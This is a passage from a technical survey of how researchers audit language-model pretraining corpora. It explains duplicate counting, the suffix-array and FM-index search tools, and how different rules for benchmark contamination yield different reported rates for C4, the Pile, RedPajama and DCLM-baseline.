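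In OSCAR, by contrast, a duplicated text has over eight copies on average. The most common, a notice that visitors must register before logging in, has 1.8 million. The most common duplicate in RedPajama is a template for a plant-name record, with about 214,000 copies. LAION-2B-en contains the caption "Front Cover" about a million times. Many of the matching captions are probably coincidences, because captions are so short that different people can describe different pictures in the same two or three words.

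Duplication affects how to read every other count from these corpora. Audits often report a share of documents, in which a text with a thousand copies counts a thousand times. If a classifier wrongly marked OSCAR's login notice as toxic, that one mistake would add 0.4 percentage points to the corpus's toxic share. A contamination rate is a share of test items, so extra copies in the corpus do not change it. The rate therefore does not distinguish a question that occurs once in the training data from one that occurs hundreds of times, even though earlier research has linked repetition to memorisation.

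Researchers who want to know what text a model was trained on should count every copy, including the Pile's deliberate repeats, but those who want to know how varied a corpus is should count each text once.

C4's score of zero rules out only exact copies, and a count of exact copies can miss a lot. peS2o is a cleaned version of S2ORC, yet Elazar and colleagues found no document with identical text in both, because the formatting differs. They also found that C4's documents make up only 0.04% of mC4-en, although mC4-en comes from a larger set of crawls that includes C4's. They suspect that formatting differences explain this low overlap too.

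### What odd document lengths revealed

The distribution of document lengths in a corpus should be fairly smooth, since there is no reason for pages of 2,000 characters to be much more common than pages of 2,001. Elazar and colleagues looked for lengths that were far more common than neighbouring lengths, then read the documents of those lengths.

Many came from templates. C4 contains a large group of pages from a reverse phone-lookup site, each with the same wording and a different number. The pages are all the same length because the phone numbers are, but no two have the same hash. Counting documents by length therefore revealed near-copies that counting duplicates missed. In C4 it also revealed snippets of JavaScript and pages that rearrange the same keywords, probably to attract search engines. RedPajama has placeholder pages for former pupils of various schools, identical except for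 the name.

Other spikes came from the corpus builders' decisions. Nearly 1% of the Pile's documents are sets of generated mathematics problems cut off at exactly 8,194 characters. OpenWebText has a spike at 100,000 characters because its builders split longer documents into pieces of that size. An auditor who searches for a passage that runs across one of these cuts will not find the whole passage in any single document.

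### Searching with an inverted index

An auditor who only wants to find one sentence doesn't need to count everything. For searches, WIMBD uses Elasticsearch, a commercial search engine built around an inverted index. Like the index at the back of a book, an inverted index lists the documents that contain each word and where the word occurs in them. To find a phrase, the software looks up the documents that contain all of its words, then checks that the words are next to each other.

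An inverted index makes it easy to combine conditions, such as finding documents that contain two given sentences anywhere in the text and in either order. WIMBD's contamination test depends on this, because it looks for documents that contain all the parts of a test item. However, the lists for common words are enormous and grow with the corpus. Elazar and colleagues add that Elasticsearch was not designed for corpora of this size, that building an index can take days and that keeping it running is expensive.

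### Suffix arrays

A suffix array doesn't need a word list. A suffix is the part of a text from any position to the end, so a text has as many suffixes as characters. The array lists the starting position of each suffix, with the suffixes in alphabetical order. Here is the array for the word "banana", with a dollar sign marking the end. Positions count from 0, and the dollar sign sorts before any letter.

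| Row | Suffix | Starts at | Character before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `$` | 6 | `a` |
| 1 | `a$` | 5 | `n` |
| 2 | `ana$` | 3 | `n` |
| 3 | `anana$` | 1 | `b` |
| 4 | `banana$` | 0 | `$` |
| 5 | `na$` | 4 | `a` |
| 6 | `nana$` | 2 | `a` |

Every occurrence of a string is the beginning of some suffix, and suffixes with the same beginning are neighbours in the list. Rows 2 and 3 start with "ana", so the string occurs twice in the text, at positions 3 and 1. The array needs to store only the positions, since the software can read the suffixes from the text.

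To find a string in the sorted list, the software compares it with the middle row, keeps the half where the string belongs and repeats. This takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens. One search finds the first matching row and another finds the last, so the software can calculate the count from those two positions without reading the matches in between.

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built suffix arrays for Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4, which total 5 trillion tokens. Their system, infini-gram, sorts suffixes that start at tokens instead of characters. It needs seven bytes per token, two for the token itself and five for a pointer to a position. The array for RedPajama took about two days to build on one machine. Infini-gram can count a phrase's occurrences in about 20 milliseconds on average, and a phrase of 1,000 tokens takes hardly longer than a phrase of two.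 It can also combine phrases with "and" and "or", as an inverted index can.

Building an array requires holding all the text it indexes in memory, so large corpora have to be split into several arrays. Splitting causes no counting errors because the software can add up the counts from each part. Liu and colleagues point out that counts can also be subtracted, so an auditor with one index for a corpus and another for a subset can get counts for the remainder without building a third.

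### The FM-index

A suffix array is bigger than the text it indexes. *Infini-gram mini* describes a system that instead uses an FM-index, which compresses the text and makes it searchable. Paolo Ferragina and Giovanni Manzini introduced the FM-index in 2000, and biologists often use it to search DNA sequences.

The FM-index stores the last column of the table above, which holds the character before each suffix. Read from top to bottom, this column is `annb$aa`, the Burrows–Wheeler transform of `banana$`. The transform reorders the characters of the original, and in long texts it tends to bring identical characters together. Software can recover the original from the transform, so the index doesn't need to store the text separately.

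A search reads the query backwards and keeps track of a range of rows. Suppose that the range includes row *s* and stops just before row *e*, and that the next character to add is *c*. The new range is

$$s' = C(c)+\mathrm{rank}(c,s),\qquad e' = C(c)+\mathrm{rank}(c,e)$$

where *C*(*c*) is the number of characters in the text that sort before *c*, and rank(*c*, *i*) is how many times *c* occurs in the first *i* characters of the transform. In `banana$`, only the dollar sign sorts before a, so *C*(a) is 1. The dollar sign, three a's and the b sort before n, so *C*(n) is 5.

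A search for "ana" starts with all seven rows, the range [0, 7), and takes three steps:

- Add the final a. There are no a's before row 0 and three before row 7, so the range becomes [1, 4). These are the three suffixes that begin with a.
- Add n in front. The first character of the transform is not an n, and the first four, `annb`, include two. The range becomes [5, 7), the two suffixes that begin with "na".
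- Add the first a. The first five characters, `annb$`, include one a, and all seven include three. The range becomes [2, 4).

The final range contains two rows, so "ana" occurs twice. The method works because putting the same character in front of several suffixes does not change their alphabetical order. The first n in the transform therefore belongs to the first suffix that begins with n, the second n belongs to the second such suffix, and so on.

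The range gives the number of matches but not their positions in the text. To locate them, the FM-index stores a sample of the suffix array's positions. If it stored only rows 0, 3 and 6 in this example, it could read directly that row 3 starts at position 1. For row 2, it would use the formula above to step back one character in the text, which leads to row 6. Row 6 starts at position 2, so row 2 starts at position 3. Infini-gram mini stores one position in every 32, which saves much space but can take dozens of steps for each match.

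### The price of a smaller index

According to *Infini-gram mini*, its index is 0.44 times the size of the text, compared with about 2 times for WIMBD's Elasticsearch index and 6 times for infini-gram's. The largest index, at 29 times the size of the text, is the one Merrill, Smith and Elazar (2024) built in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* to measure how much the Pythia models copy from the Pile. It is a suffix automaton, a network in which every path from the starting point spells out a string from the corpus. To build it, they had to split the Pile into 30 parts and index each one on a separate machine.

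| System | Structure | Text indexed | Index size relative to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rusty-DAWG | Suffix automaton | 1.3 TB | 29 |
| infini-gram | Suffix array | 12 TB | 6 (but see below) |
| WIMBD | Inverted index | 35 TB | About 2 |
| infini-gram mini | FM-index | 46 TB | 0.44 |

The figure of 6 for infini-gram is probably too high. It seems to be based on an array with an entry for every byte of text, which would need five bytes for the pointer and one for the text. But infini-gram has an entry for every token, and a token usually covers several characters. In *SoftMatcha 2*, Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) built an infini-gram index for FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection from FineWeb. The index took 9.9 terabytes for 6.7 terabytes of text, a ratio of about 1.5. Marone and Van Durme's figure for a suffix array of C4, 1.92, is also much closer to 1.5 than to 6. An infini-gram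 index is therefore three or four times the size of an FM-index, not fourteen times as the published ratios imply.

That still expands what outsiders can search. The system's developers indexed 45.6 terabytes of text from the Pile, DCLM-baseline and three Common Crawl snapshots from early 2025. This took 49.8 days on one machine with 128 virtual processors, and would have taken 19 hours on 75 such machines. They estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, about a petabyte, would take 1,200 machine-days.

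Duplicate text slows sorting because comparing two suffixes takes longer when they begin with the same long passage. This is why a 653 GB portion of the Pile took 11.6 hours to sort, while a slightly larger portion of DCLM-baseline took 8.2 hours. Building an FM-index is slow even without much duplication. Yoneda and colleagues built an infini-gram index for all of FineWeb-Edu in 61 hours, but their attempt to build an FM-index with infini-gram mini ran out of time.

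The smaller index is also slower to use. Counting a string of ten characters takes up to 0.4 seconds, and counting one of 1,000 characters in DCLM-baseline takes 25 seconds. Retrieving documents is a bigger problem because the index does not contain the text in its original order. The software has to rebuild a document one character at a time, jumping to a different part of the disk for each. Retrieving a passage of 3,000 characters takes 1.9 seconds from the Pile and 4.5 seconds from DCLM-baseline, compared with milliseconds in infini-gram. Searching for documents that contain two phrases is impractical, because the software would first have to work out the position of every match for both.

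An auditor checking thousands of test questions against several web crawls mostly needs to know whether each string occurs, and infini-gram mini can check this using a modest amount of disk space. A suffix array or an inverted index takes more space, but is worth it for reading the surrounding documents or combining several phrases.

### Tracing a model's answers to its training data

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reverses the usual direction of an audit by starting from a model's output. It uses infini-gram to connect the OLMo models' answers to their training text. For the largest of these models, the index covers 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including data from later stages of training.

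When a user asks for a trace, the software first finds every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data. A stretch must consist of whole words, stay within one sentence and not be part of a longer match. Checking every possible stretch separately would be slow, so the software uses the suffix array. For each position in the answer, it looks up all the text from there to the end. That whole string is almost never in the corpus, but the search finds where it would belong in the alphabetical list, and the longest match must be with one of the two neighbouring entries. For instance, looking up "anab" in the banana table leads to the gap between rows 2 and 3, which both begin with "ana".

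Most of these matches are ordinary phrases. To pick out the interesting ones, the software multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, which tend to be long or contain rare words, at a rate of one for every 20 tokens in the answer. It then fetches up to ten documents for each match, merges any overlaps and uses BM25 to rank the documents by how well they fit the whole conversation. In a test on 98 conversations, this took 4.46 seconds on average for answers of about 458 tokens.

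When an OLMo model solved a problem from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the trace showed that one line of its calculation appeared word for word in the data from a later stage of training. In another example, a phrase in a Tolkien-style story matched a piece of fan fiction about hobbits.

But a match does not show that the model got the words from that document. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence that it is true. The infini-gram study took human-written text from the Pile's validation set, removed training documents that overlapped heavily with it, and measured how much of the text still matched. At a typical point in the text, the previous six tokens occurred together somewhere in the training set. Because new human writing so often repeats short sequences from earlier writing, a short match in a model's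 answer is weak evidence of copying.

The retrieved documents are also not always relevant. In the developers' evaluation, GPT-4o rated the top-ranked document relevant in 63% of the conversations. The tool also displays up to 500 tokens of training text around each match, which can reveal personal information or copyrighted writing to someone who was not looking for it.

### What exact search misses

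Every index described so far finds only the string the user typed. In FineWeb-Edu, "olympics gold medalist" occurs 838 times, while "Olympic gold medalist" occurs 95,816 times and the British spelling, "Olympic gold medallist", occurs 22,506 times. A search for the first phrase finds less than 1% of the occurrences of all three.

Differences too small for a reader to notice can also prevent a match. Infini-gram mini is case-sensitive, so it would not match a question about "dc" and "ac" circuits with a page that writes "DC" and "AC". Yoneda and colleagues found such a pair. The question comes from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, and the page contains the question's sentence completed with the answer.

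Code is especially easy to disguise, because a programmer can rename every variable without changing what a program does. Gurioli and colleagues tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name split what would have been a long match into short fragments that many other programs also contained. On passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure that rewards ranking the true source near the top. It did better than the rival on seven-token passages, but only because few of them contained a renamed variable.

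SoftMatcha 2, built by Yoneda and colleagues, does not require an exact match. It represents each word by a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar uses. It can then replace a word in the query with a related one, or add or drop a minor word. The number of possible variations grows quickly with the length of the query, so the software builds them up one word at a time and discards any beginning that does not occur in the corpus. On the 1.4 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, 95% of searches finished in less than 0.28 seconds. The index is 21.6 terabytes, a little over three times the size of the text.

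Yoneda and colleagues used it to look for 2,564 test items from seven benchmarks. Exact matching flagged 338 of them, and soft matching flagged 36 more. The researchers read those 36 and judged 29 to be real matches. Of these, 18 had small changes in wording or punctuation, and 11 were the same problem with different numbers.

The 9% increase is modest, but it is a lower limit on what exact search missed, because SoftMatcha 2 compares individual words. It cannot tell that "U.S." and "United States" mean the same thing, and it would be even less likely to find a question that someone had rewritten from scratch or translated into another language.

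## What counts as benchmark contamination

Exact search misses altered copies of test items and also finds text unrelated to any leak. A match shows only that two strings are the same, so before calling it contamination, an auditor has to consider what a model could learn about the test from the matching text. The auditor also has to choose a matching rule, and the same web page can count as contaminated under one published rule but not under another.

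### What the matching text gives away

A test item usually has an input, which the model receives, and a label, the answer it should give. An overlap between an item and a corpus can expose either part or both.

| Case | What the corpus contains | What a model could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Input and label | The question with its answer | The answer itself |
| Input alone | The question without its answer | The wording of the question |
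| Source text | The passage or page from which someone wrote the item | Background facts, and sometimes the answer |
| Chance match | The same words in an unrelated text | Nothing about the item |

Dodge and colleagues report input-and-label matches separately from input matches. In a summarisation benchmark the label is a text, so a copy of the summary is enough to expose the answer. The answer can also appear in a different format from the benchmark's. For example, a research paper in the Pile quotes a multiple-choice question about a hawk looking for prey and includes the correct option, a gecko, in a sentence. *Infini-gram mini* warns that a model could infer the answer from text like this.

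QNLI, a benchmark built from Wikipedia, shows why source text needs its own category. Each item pairs a question with a sentence, and the model has to decide whether the sentence contains the answer. Dodge and colleagues found 53.6% of the test sentences in C4 but only 1.8% of the questions. A posted copy of the whole test set would have included both, so the sentences probably appear because C4 contains a lot of Wikipedia text, which doesn't label whether a sentence answers a particular question. Since a verbatim copy of an item has to include the question, at most 1.8% of the items could have leaked in full, though the sentence figure alone might suggest that half the test had leaked.

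OpenAI met the same problem when it checked GPT-3's training data. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), its matching rule flagged over 90% of the items in three reading-comprehension benchmarks. In every overlap the researchers inspected, the training data contained the passage but not the questions and answers. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, make a similar point about BoolQ, which had the highest match rate of 12 benchmarks in all four corpora they sampled. Each BoolQ item pairs a passage with a yes-or-no question about it. The model receives the passage during the test anyway, and a match on the passage does not reveal the answer.

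A benchmark's source text can contain the test items themselves, often with answers, if its creators took the questions from a published exam. The 2024 AIME problems, for example, are on a public website that publishes the competition's papers. Training on such a page has the same effect on a model as training on a page that copied the questions from the benchmark.

Chance matches mostly affect short items. The CommonsenseQA question "Where do you buy vegetables?" also occurs in unrelated dialogue in DCLM-baseline. GPT-3's developers checked anagram puzzles, in which the model has to unscramble a word, by searching for runs of only two words because the puzzles are so short. Most of the matches they inspected were palindromes or trivial puzzles such as "kayak = kayak".

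### Rules that look for a shared n-gram

GPT-3's rule flags a test item if any run of 13 words in it also occurs in the training data. An item shorter than 13 words must match in full. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, add that OpenAI first converted both texts to lowercase and removed punctuation, and that the length of the run varied from 8 to 13 words depending on the benchmark.

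OpenAI designed the rule to flag too much rather than too little. The company had tried to delete the overlapping text before training, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining would have cost too much, so it wanted to identify a subset of each benchmark that was almost certainly clean. Over-flagging suits that purpose, but it overstates the contamination rate, because a single stock phrase or quoted passage is enough to flag an item.

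Matching shorter n-grams (runs of *n* words) produces more chance matches. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) reports a check of 50 science questions that an Armenian language model had answered perfectly. None shared a run of eight words with the training corpus it was checked against, but 15 shared a run of five. At most 5.9% of any question's 5-grams appeared in the corpus, which suggests ordinary scientific phrasing rather than a leak. Longer n-grams miss edited copies, because changing one word breaks every n-gram that includes it. They also fail on short items, and *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) notes that an 8-gram rule is impractical for texts of fewer than eight words.

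Many developers have adopted 13-grams, but they do not all mean the same thing by a 13-gram match:

- *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an open pretraining corpus, removes common words such as "the" and "of" before forming the n-grams. Thirteen of the remaining words can span a much longer stretch of the original. The rule also ignores any 13-gram that occurs in the benchmark's own training set.
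- Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) exempts 13-grams that are common in Wikipedia and the training data. If no other 13-gram matches, a second check measures the share of 7-grams in common.
- Li (2026), in *L20-Edu-135M*, treats a 13-gram match only as grounds for a closer look. A training example is rejected only if its longest common subsequence with the test item (the longest series of tokens that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed) has a ratio of at least 0.60. This weeds out chance matches, but it cannot recover a copy that the 13-gram search missed.
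- Liu and colleagues measured the overlap from the other side when they prepared data for infini-gram. They dropped a training document if at least 80% of the document's 13-grams occurred in the evaluation set.

Liu and colleagues' rule works well for their purpose of removing copies of whole documents in the Pile's evaluation sets, but it would miss a test question quoted on a long page. A 25-word question contains 13 13-grams, while a 1,000-word page contains 988, so only about 1% of the page's 13-grams would match.

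### Rules that require a whole field

Dodge and colleagues count a match only if an entire field of the item, such as the question or the sentence, occurs in the corpus, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. This rule seldom flags a long item by mistake, but it misses a copy if even one word has changed. It also gives lower match rates for long texts than for short ones, partly because a long text has more places where a copy can differ.

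WIMBD counts an item as contaminated only if all of its input fields occur in the same document, so an item whose two sentences appear only on different websites does not count. This rule prevents many false positives on QNLI, because a Wikipedia article normally contains an item's sentence but not its question.

Elazar and colleagues describe the resulting rate as an upper bound on exact-match contamination, because the rule ignores labels and the order of the fields. A document counts even if the two sentences are far apart, in reverse order and without the answer. The rate can still understate contamination in general, because a copy with one word changed in either field does not count. The true share of test items whose answers a corpus gives away could therefore be higher or lower than WIMBD's figure.

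### Rules that score a partial match

Other rules measure how much of an item occurs in the corpus and then apply a threshold. The score depends on the unit of counting. If an item has 20 tokens and the corpus contains 10 of them in a row, half of the item's tokens match, but only three of its thirteen 8-grams do (23%).

Singh and colleagues describe examples of both approaches. Google counted 8-grams for its PaLM model and flagged an item if over 70% of its 8-grams occurred in the training data. Meta counted tokens for Llama 2. It looked for matching stretches of at least 10 tokens and allowed up to four to differ, so that small formatting changes would not hide a copy.

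Infini-gram mini's rule borrows Llama 2's thresholds but counts strings of 50 characters, starting a new string at each word. If *S* is the set of these strings in an item, the score is

$$\eta=\frac{\text{number of strings in } S \text{ that occur in the corpus}}{|S|}$$

An item is clean if η is below 20%, suspicious from 20% up to 80%, and dirty at 80% or more. The developers search only for the question, or for the passage in benchmarks that supply one, reasoning that answers are often too short to identify an item. A flag therefore doesn't show whether the answer was exposed, and a reading-comprehension item may be dirty only because its passage is online. The rule is stricter than GPT-3's because it is sensitive to capitals and punctuation, but looser because the matching strings can come from different documents.

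Singh and colleagues propose counting only the longest match, so that unrelated fragments, such as the stock phrase "to make every square inch of the", don't add up and inflate an item's contamination score. They compared rules by how much the flagged items appeared to raise models' scores, and the longest match generally worked best. Rules missed contamination that mattered when they set *n* above 8 or ignored strings that occurred only once or a few times in the corpus. The comparison has no independent record of which items leaked, so it favours rules that flag items on which models do well, whatever the reason.

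Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) combines several of these ideas to clean data for later stages of training. If a training prompt contains at least half of a test question's n-grams, or is similar enough to it in meaning, a language model classifies the prompt as contaminated or not. Comparing meaning is designed to catch reworded copies, which string matching tends to miss.

### How decon scores an item

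The Allen Institute for AI's decon tool, described in *Olmo 3* (2025), is designed to find text derived from a test item while ignoring the item's source material. It splits each test item into a question, an answer and a passage, if there is one. It then indexes the n-grams in the questions and samples n-grams from each training document. When a sampled n-gram matches, decon checks the text on both sides and tracks which test items continue to match. It drops an item after 11 misses, so a few edits do not end the search.

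The overlap between a stretch of training text and a question is

$$O=\frac{\sum_{x\in U_t\cap U_e}\mathrm{idf}(x)}{\sum_{y\in U_e}\mathrm{idf}(y)}$$

where *U<sub>t</sub>* is the set of distinct n-grams in the training text and *U<sub>e</sub>* is the set in the question. The weight idf(*x*), short for inverse document frequency, is higher for n-grams that occur in fewer test items. A shared technical phrase therefore counts for more than "which of the following is true".

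If the question matches well enough, the software looks for the answer and the passage nearby and combines the results.

| Parts of the item | Question | Answer | Passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1.00 | – | – |
| Question and answer | 0.75 | 0.25 | – |
| Question and passage | 0.85 | – | 0.15 |
| All three | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Passages get a low weight because of the problem with QNLI and BoolQ. The search begins with the question, so a page that contains only the passage is never flagged. If a question has fewer than 20 distinct n-grams, some of its weight shifts to the other parts. A question with 10 keeps three-quarters of its weight.

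Short texts also have to match more closely than long ones. The configuration suggests that a text of up to 20 tokens needs a perfect match and that the requirement falls to 80% at 50 tokens. However, the formula printed in *Olmo 3* reduces the overlap score of long texts, which would have the opposite effect. Anyone reimplementing the tool would need to check the code to see which rule it applies.

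*K2-Horizon* describes a stricter configuration that used 8-token n-grams for questions instead of the default of 5 and removed every document that scored 0.85 or higher. With the standard weights, a copy of a question without its answer scores at most 0.75 and stays in the corpus, so the K2 Team mostly removed input-and-label copies. About seven in eight of the removed matches scored at least 0.95, so they were close to verbatim. The team acknowledges that the tool does not find paraphrases or translations.

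### One question under five rules

An MMLU question about business finance shows how much these choices matter. It concerns a company that extends its credit period from 30 to 60 days, and the right answer is that the average collection period will increase. Infini-gram mini found a copy on a website in a Common Crawl snapshot from early 2025. The copy includes the answer, A, but it has a colon after the question and labels the options A to D, whereas the benchmark has no colon and labels them 0 to 3.

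The question is 25 words and 136 characters long. The table applies each rule to the question alone, then to the question and its labelled options as a single string. The last column is for a hypothetical web copy that has "the similar action" instead of "a similar action".

| Rule | Question by itself | Question and labelled options | Question with one word changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, with *n* = 13 | Flagged (13 of 13 n-grams) | Flagged | Missed (0 of 13) |
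| Dodge and colleagues | Found | Missed | Missed |
| WIMBD | Found | Found, if each option is a separate field | Missed |
| Infini-gram mini | Dirty (16 of 16 strings) | Suspicious (16 of 40) | Suspicious (5 of 16) |
| decon, K2-Horizon's settings | Full overlap | Removed (score of 1.0 with the answer) | Kept (about 0.7 with the answer) |

The option labels alone make a whole-string search fail, because removing punctuation turns "0)" into "0" and "A)" into "a", which still differ. They also lower η from 100% to 40%, since every 50-character string that reaches into the options includes a label or the place where the colon is missing. The same page therefore counts as dirty if the auditor searches for the question, but only as suspicious if the search is for the whole item.

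The changed word is the thirteenth of 25, so it falls within all thirteen 13-grams. With *n* = 8, ten of the eighteen n-grams would survive, and GPT-3's rule would still flag the item. *MixtureVitae*'s version would probably flag it too, because it removes common words, including "a" and "the". The table's result for decon assumes that each word is one token and that all n-grams have equal weight. Even with the default 5-grams, the score would be about 0.82, just below K2-Horizon's cut-off.

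None of the five rules depends on the website's answer key. If the page had listed the four options without marking the right one, decon would still have found the text of the correct answer next to the question and given the page the maximum score. Distinguishing the two cases requires reading the page. Infini-gram mini used GPT-4o-mini for this, but showed it only about 850 characters around one matching string. An answer key at the bottom of a long quiz would be outside that window, and the model would wrongly conclude that the page exposed only the question.

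### What a reported rate must state

A contamination rate is interpretable only if the report states five things:

- **The matching rule**, including the length of any n-gram and whether it consists of words, tokens or characters.
- **The field matched.** For QNLI in C4, this alone makes the difference between 1.8% and 53.6%.
- **The normalisation**, meaning any changes to capitals, punctuation, common words or option labels before the comparison.
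- **The threshold** at which a partial match counts, and whether it applies to a share of the test item or of the training document.
- **The corpus version**, including the snapshot, the stage of cleaning and how much of the corpus the auditor searched. Kim and colleagues, for instance, searched samples of at most a million documents from each corpus, so their rates cannot be compared directly with those from a search of the full text.

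## How much benchmark text is in C4, The Pile, RedPajama and newer corpora

Published contamination rates range from 0% to 100%, and the same benchmark can have a rate of 0% in one corpus and 100% in another. Differences in matching rules explain part of this spread. The rest depends on which pages and files each corpus includes, since a single file can contain a whole test set.

### Sentences and pairs of sentences in C4

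Dodge and colleagues began with benchmarks whose labels are themselves texts, such as summaries, and searched C4 for exact copies of them.

| Label text | Share found in C4 |
|---|---|
| TIFU, short summaries of Reddit posts | 24.88% |
| XSum, one-sentence summaries of BBC articles | 15.49% |
| AMR2.0, sentences paired with diagrams of their meaning | 10.43% |
| WikiBio, short biographies from Wikipedia | 3.72% |
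| TIFU, long summaries of Reddit posts | 1.87% |

The thirteenfold difference in measured leakage between the two sets of TIFU summaries is probably due to length, because a search for whole texts finds long ones less often than short ones. Both sets come from the same Reddit forum, so a real difference that large would be odd. Marone and Van Durme's measure, which accounts for length, gave almost equal figures for the two sets in the Pile.

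The same search covered two parts of LAMA, which tests knowledge using short, templated statements of fact. C4 contains 4.6% of one part and 5.7% of the other, word for word. Dodge and colleagues point out that a model could get these items right by retrieving the matching sentence. But these matches matter less than they would in a test of summarising or reasoning, because a model has to have read a fact somewhere to know it.

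Dodge and colleagues searched for the inputs of GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests. The rates they found ranged from 1.8% for QNLI's questions to 53.6% for its sentences. Six of the tests they searched for give the model a pair of texts. Elazar and colleagues later searched C4 for the same six, counting an item only if both texts were in one document.

| Test | First text found in C4 | Second text found in C4 | Both found in one document |
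|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 53.6% | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| STS-B | 18.3% | 18.6% | 3.5% |
| MNLI | 15.2% | 14.2% | 1.7% |
| RTE | 6.0% | 10.8% | 0.2% |
| WNLI | 4.8% | 2.1% | 0% |
| MRPC | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0.1% |

Most of the matches disappear under the second rule because the individual sentences, which came from news articles or Wikipedia, are often online, but the pairs mostly are not. MNLI gives an idea of how many matches are coincidences. Each item asks whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another. Paid annotators wrote the hypotheses for the test, yet C4 contains 14.2% of them, probably because many are short and ordinary.

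Dodge and colleagues found no case in which C4 contained inputs and labels together from a hosted copy of a dataset. This may be because C4 excludes unpunctuated lines and text with curly brackets, and people usually share datasets as tables or as JSON, a data format that uses curly brackets.

### Whole test sets in RedPajama

Elazar and colleagues took their benchmarks from PromptSource, a collection of prompts for 279 datasets. They kept the 82 datasets that they could download automatically and that had a test set and at least two input fields, then searched for them in C4, OSCAR, the Pile and RedPajama. The two-field requirement excludes many single-input tests, so the 82 are not a representative sample of benchmarks.

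For 67 of the 82, the rate was below 5% in all four corpora. Elazar and colleagues describe these 67 as absent from the corpora, which is a little too strong, because RedPajama contains 4.28% of XSum and 2.82% of Gigaword, a set of news headlines. The other 15 are really 11 datasets, since four occur twice under different names. RTE, for example, belongs both to GLUE and to its successor SuperGLUE, and the datasets listed as SICK and SemEval-2014 are essentially the same. These are the six with the highest rates in RedPajama:

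| Benchmark | C4 | OSCAR | The Pile | RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 0.60% | 1.00% | 1.20% | 100% |
| RTE | 0.20% | 0.17% | 0.13% | 67.47% |
| WiC | 64.43% | 49.43% | 18.57% | 60.21% |
| WSC273 | 29.30% | 30.40% | 32.23% | 58.24% |
| SICK | 0.31% | 0.18% | 4.79% | 52.61% |
| LIAR | 29.23% | 13.95% | 10.91% | 45.05% |

COPA asks which of two sentences is the more likely cause or effect of a third. C4 contains 3 of its 500 test items, and RedPajama contains all 500. RedPajama includes C4, so the other items must come from its remaining sources, which are Common Crawl pages, GitHub code, scientific papers, books, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange. GitHub is the most likely source, because researchers often keep test files next to their code and RedPajama had no filter like C4's bracket rule to remove them. One such file would be enough to produce a rate of 100%. RTE and SICK probably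 arrived in a similar way, as both are also rare in C4 and common in RedPajama. This is an inference, because the published rates are for whole corpora, not for individual sources. Anyone with a searchable index of RedPajama could check it by searching for a few COPA sentences to see which documents contain them.

A corpus may contain every question in a test set without the answers. SuperGLUE, which includes COPA, distributes its test questions without labels, although COPA's original release has them. WIMBD searches only for inputs, so its contamination rate would be 100% whether the corpus contained the labeled or the unlabeled version.

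WiC's rates are high for a different reason. Each item gives two sentences containing the same word and asks whether the word means the same thing in both. The sentences come from dictionaries such as WordNet and Wiktionary, so a copy of the dictionary entry will often include both. The entry may also reveal the answer, because two examples under one definition must share a meaning. LIAR consists of politicians' statements that the website PolitiFact has rated for truth, and PolitiFact's pages show the ratings.

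The Pile has the highest rate for AESLC, a test of writing email subject lines, with 45.49% of the items compared with 1.57% in C4. AESLC's emails come from the Enron collection, which is also one of the Pile's 22 sources, so the Pile contains much of the test set even though its makers didn't copy the benchmark itself.

A rate of zero can also mislead. The Pile includes many mathematics problems generated by a DeepMind program. Three of the 82 datasets are algebra tests from the same program, and the Pile contains 0.00% of each. Training on the Pile therefore includes thousands of very similar problems, though none of the test items. This is legitimate, since DeepMind published training problems for the purpose, but it makes the tests easier for a model trained on the Pile than for one trained on C4.

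RedPajama includes C4, so its WiC rate should be at least as high as C4's, but it is four points lower. Search errors or small differences in the text can evidently shift a rate by that much.

### Current benchmarks in the Pile and DCLM-baseline

Most of the tests in those two audits are now too easy to distinguish between strong models. *Infini-gram mini* covers 24 benchmarks that developers have used more recently and searches for up to 1,000 test items from each. An item is dirty if the corpus contains at least 80% of its 50-character strings. The table gives the share of items that were dirty in the Pile, DCLM-baseline and Common Crawl's January 2025 snapshot.

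| Benchmark | Subject | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Questions about Wikipedia passages | 2.8% | 40.1% | 2.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | School science, harder questions | 1.4% | 32.6% | 11.9% |
| ARC-Easy | School science, easier questions | 1.5% | 32.3% | 5.4% |
| MMLU | School and professional subjects | 13.2% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| CoQA | Conversations about a passage | 8.0% | 18.4% | 7.4% |
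| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 5.9% | 16.2% | 7.1% |
| OpenbookQA | Elementary science | 10.8% | 15.6% | 14.6% |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 0.6% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic in words | 0% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| WinoGrande | What a blank in a sentence refers to | 0% | 0% | 0% |

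Five other benchmarks had no dirty items in any of the three: HellaSwag, LiveCodeBench, Humanity's Last Exam and two versions of the programming test HumanEval.

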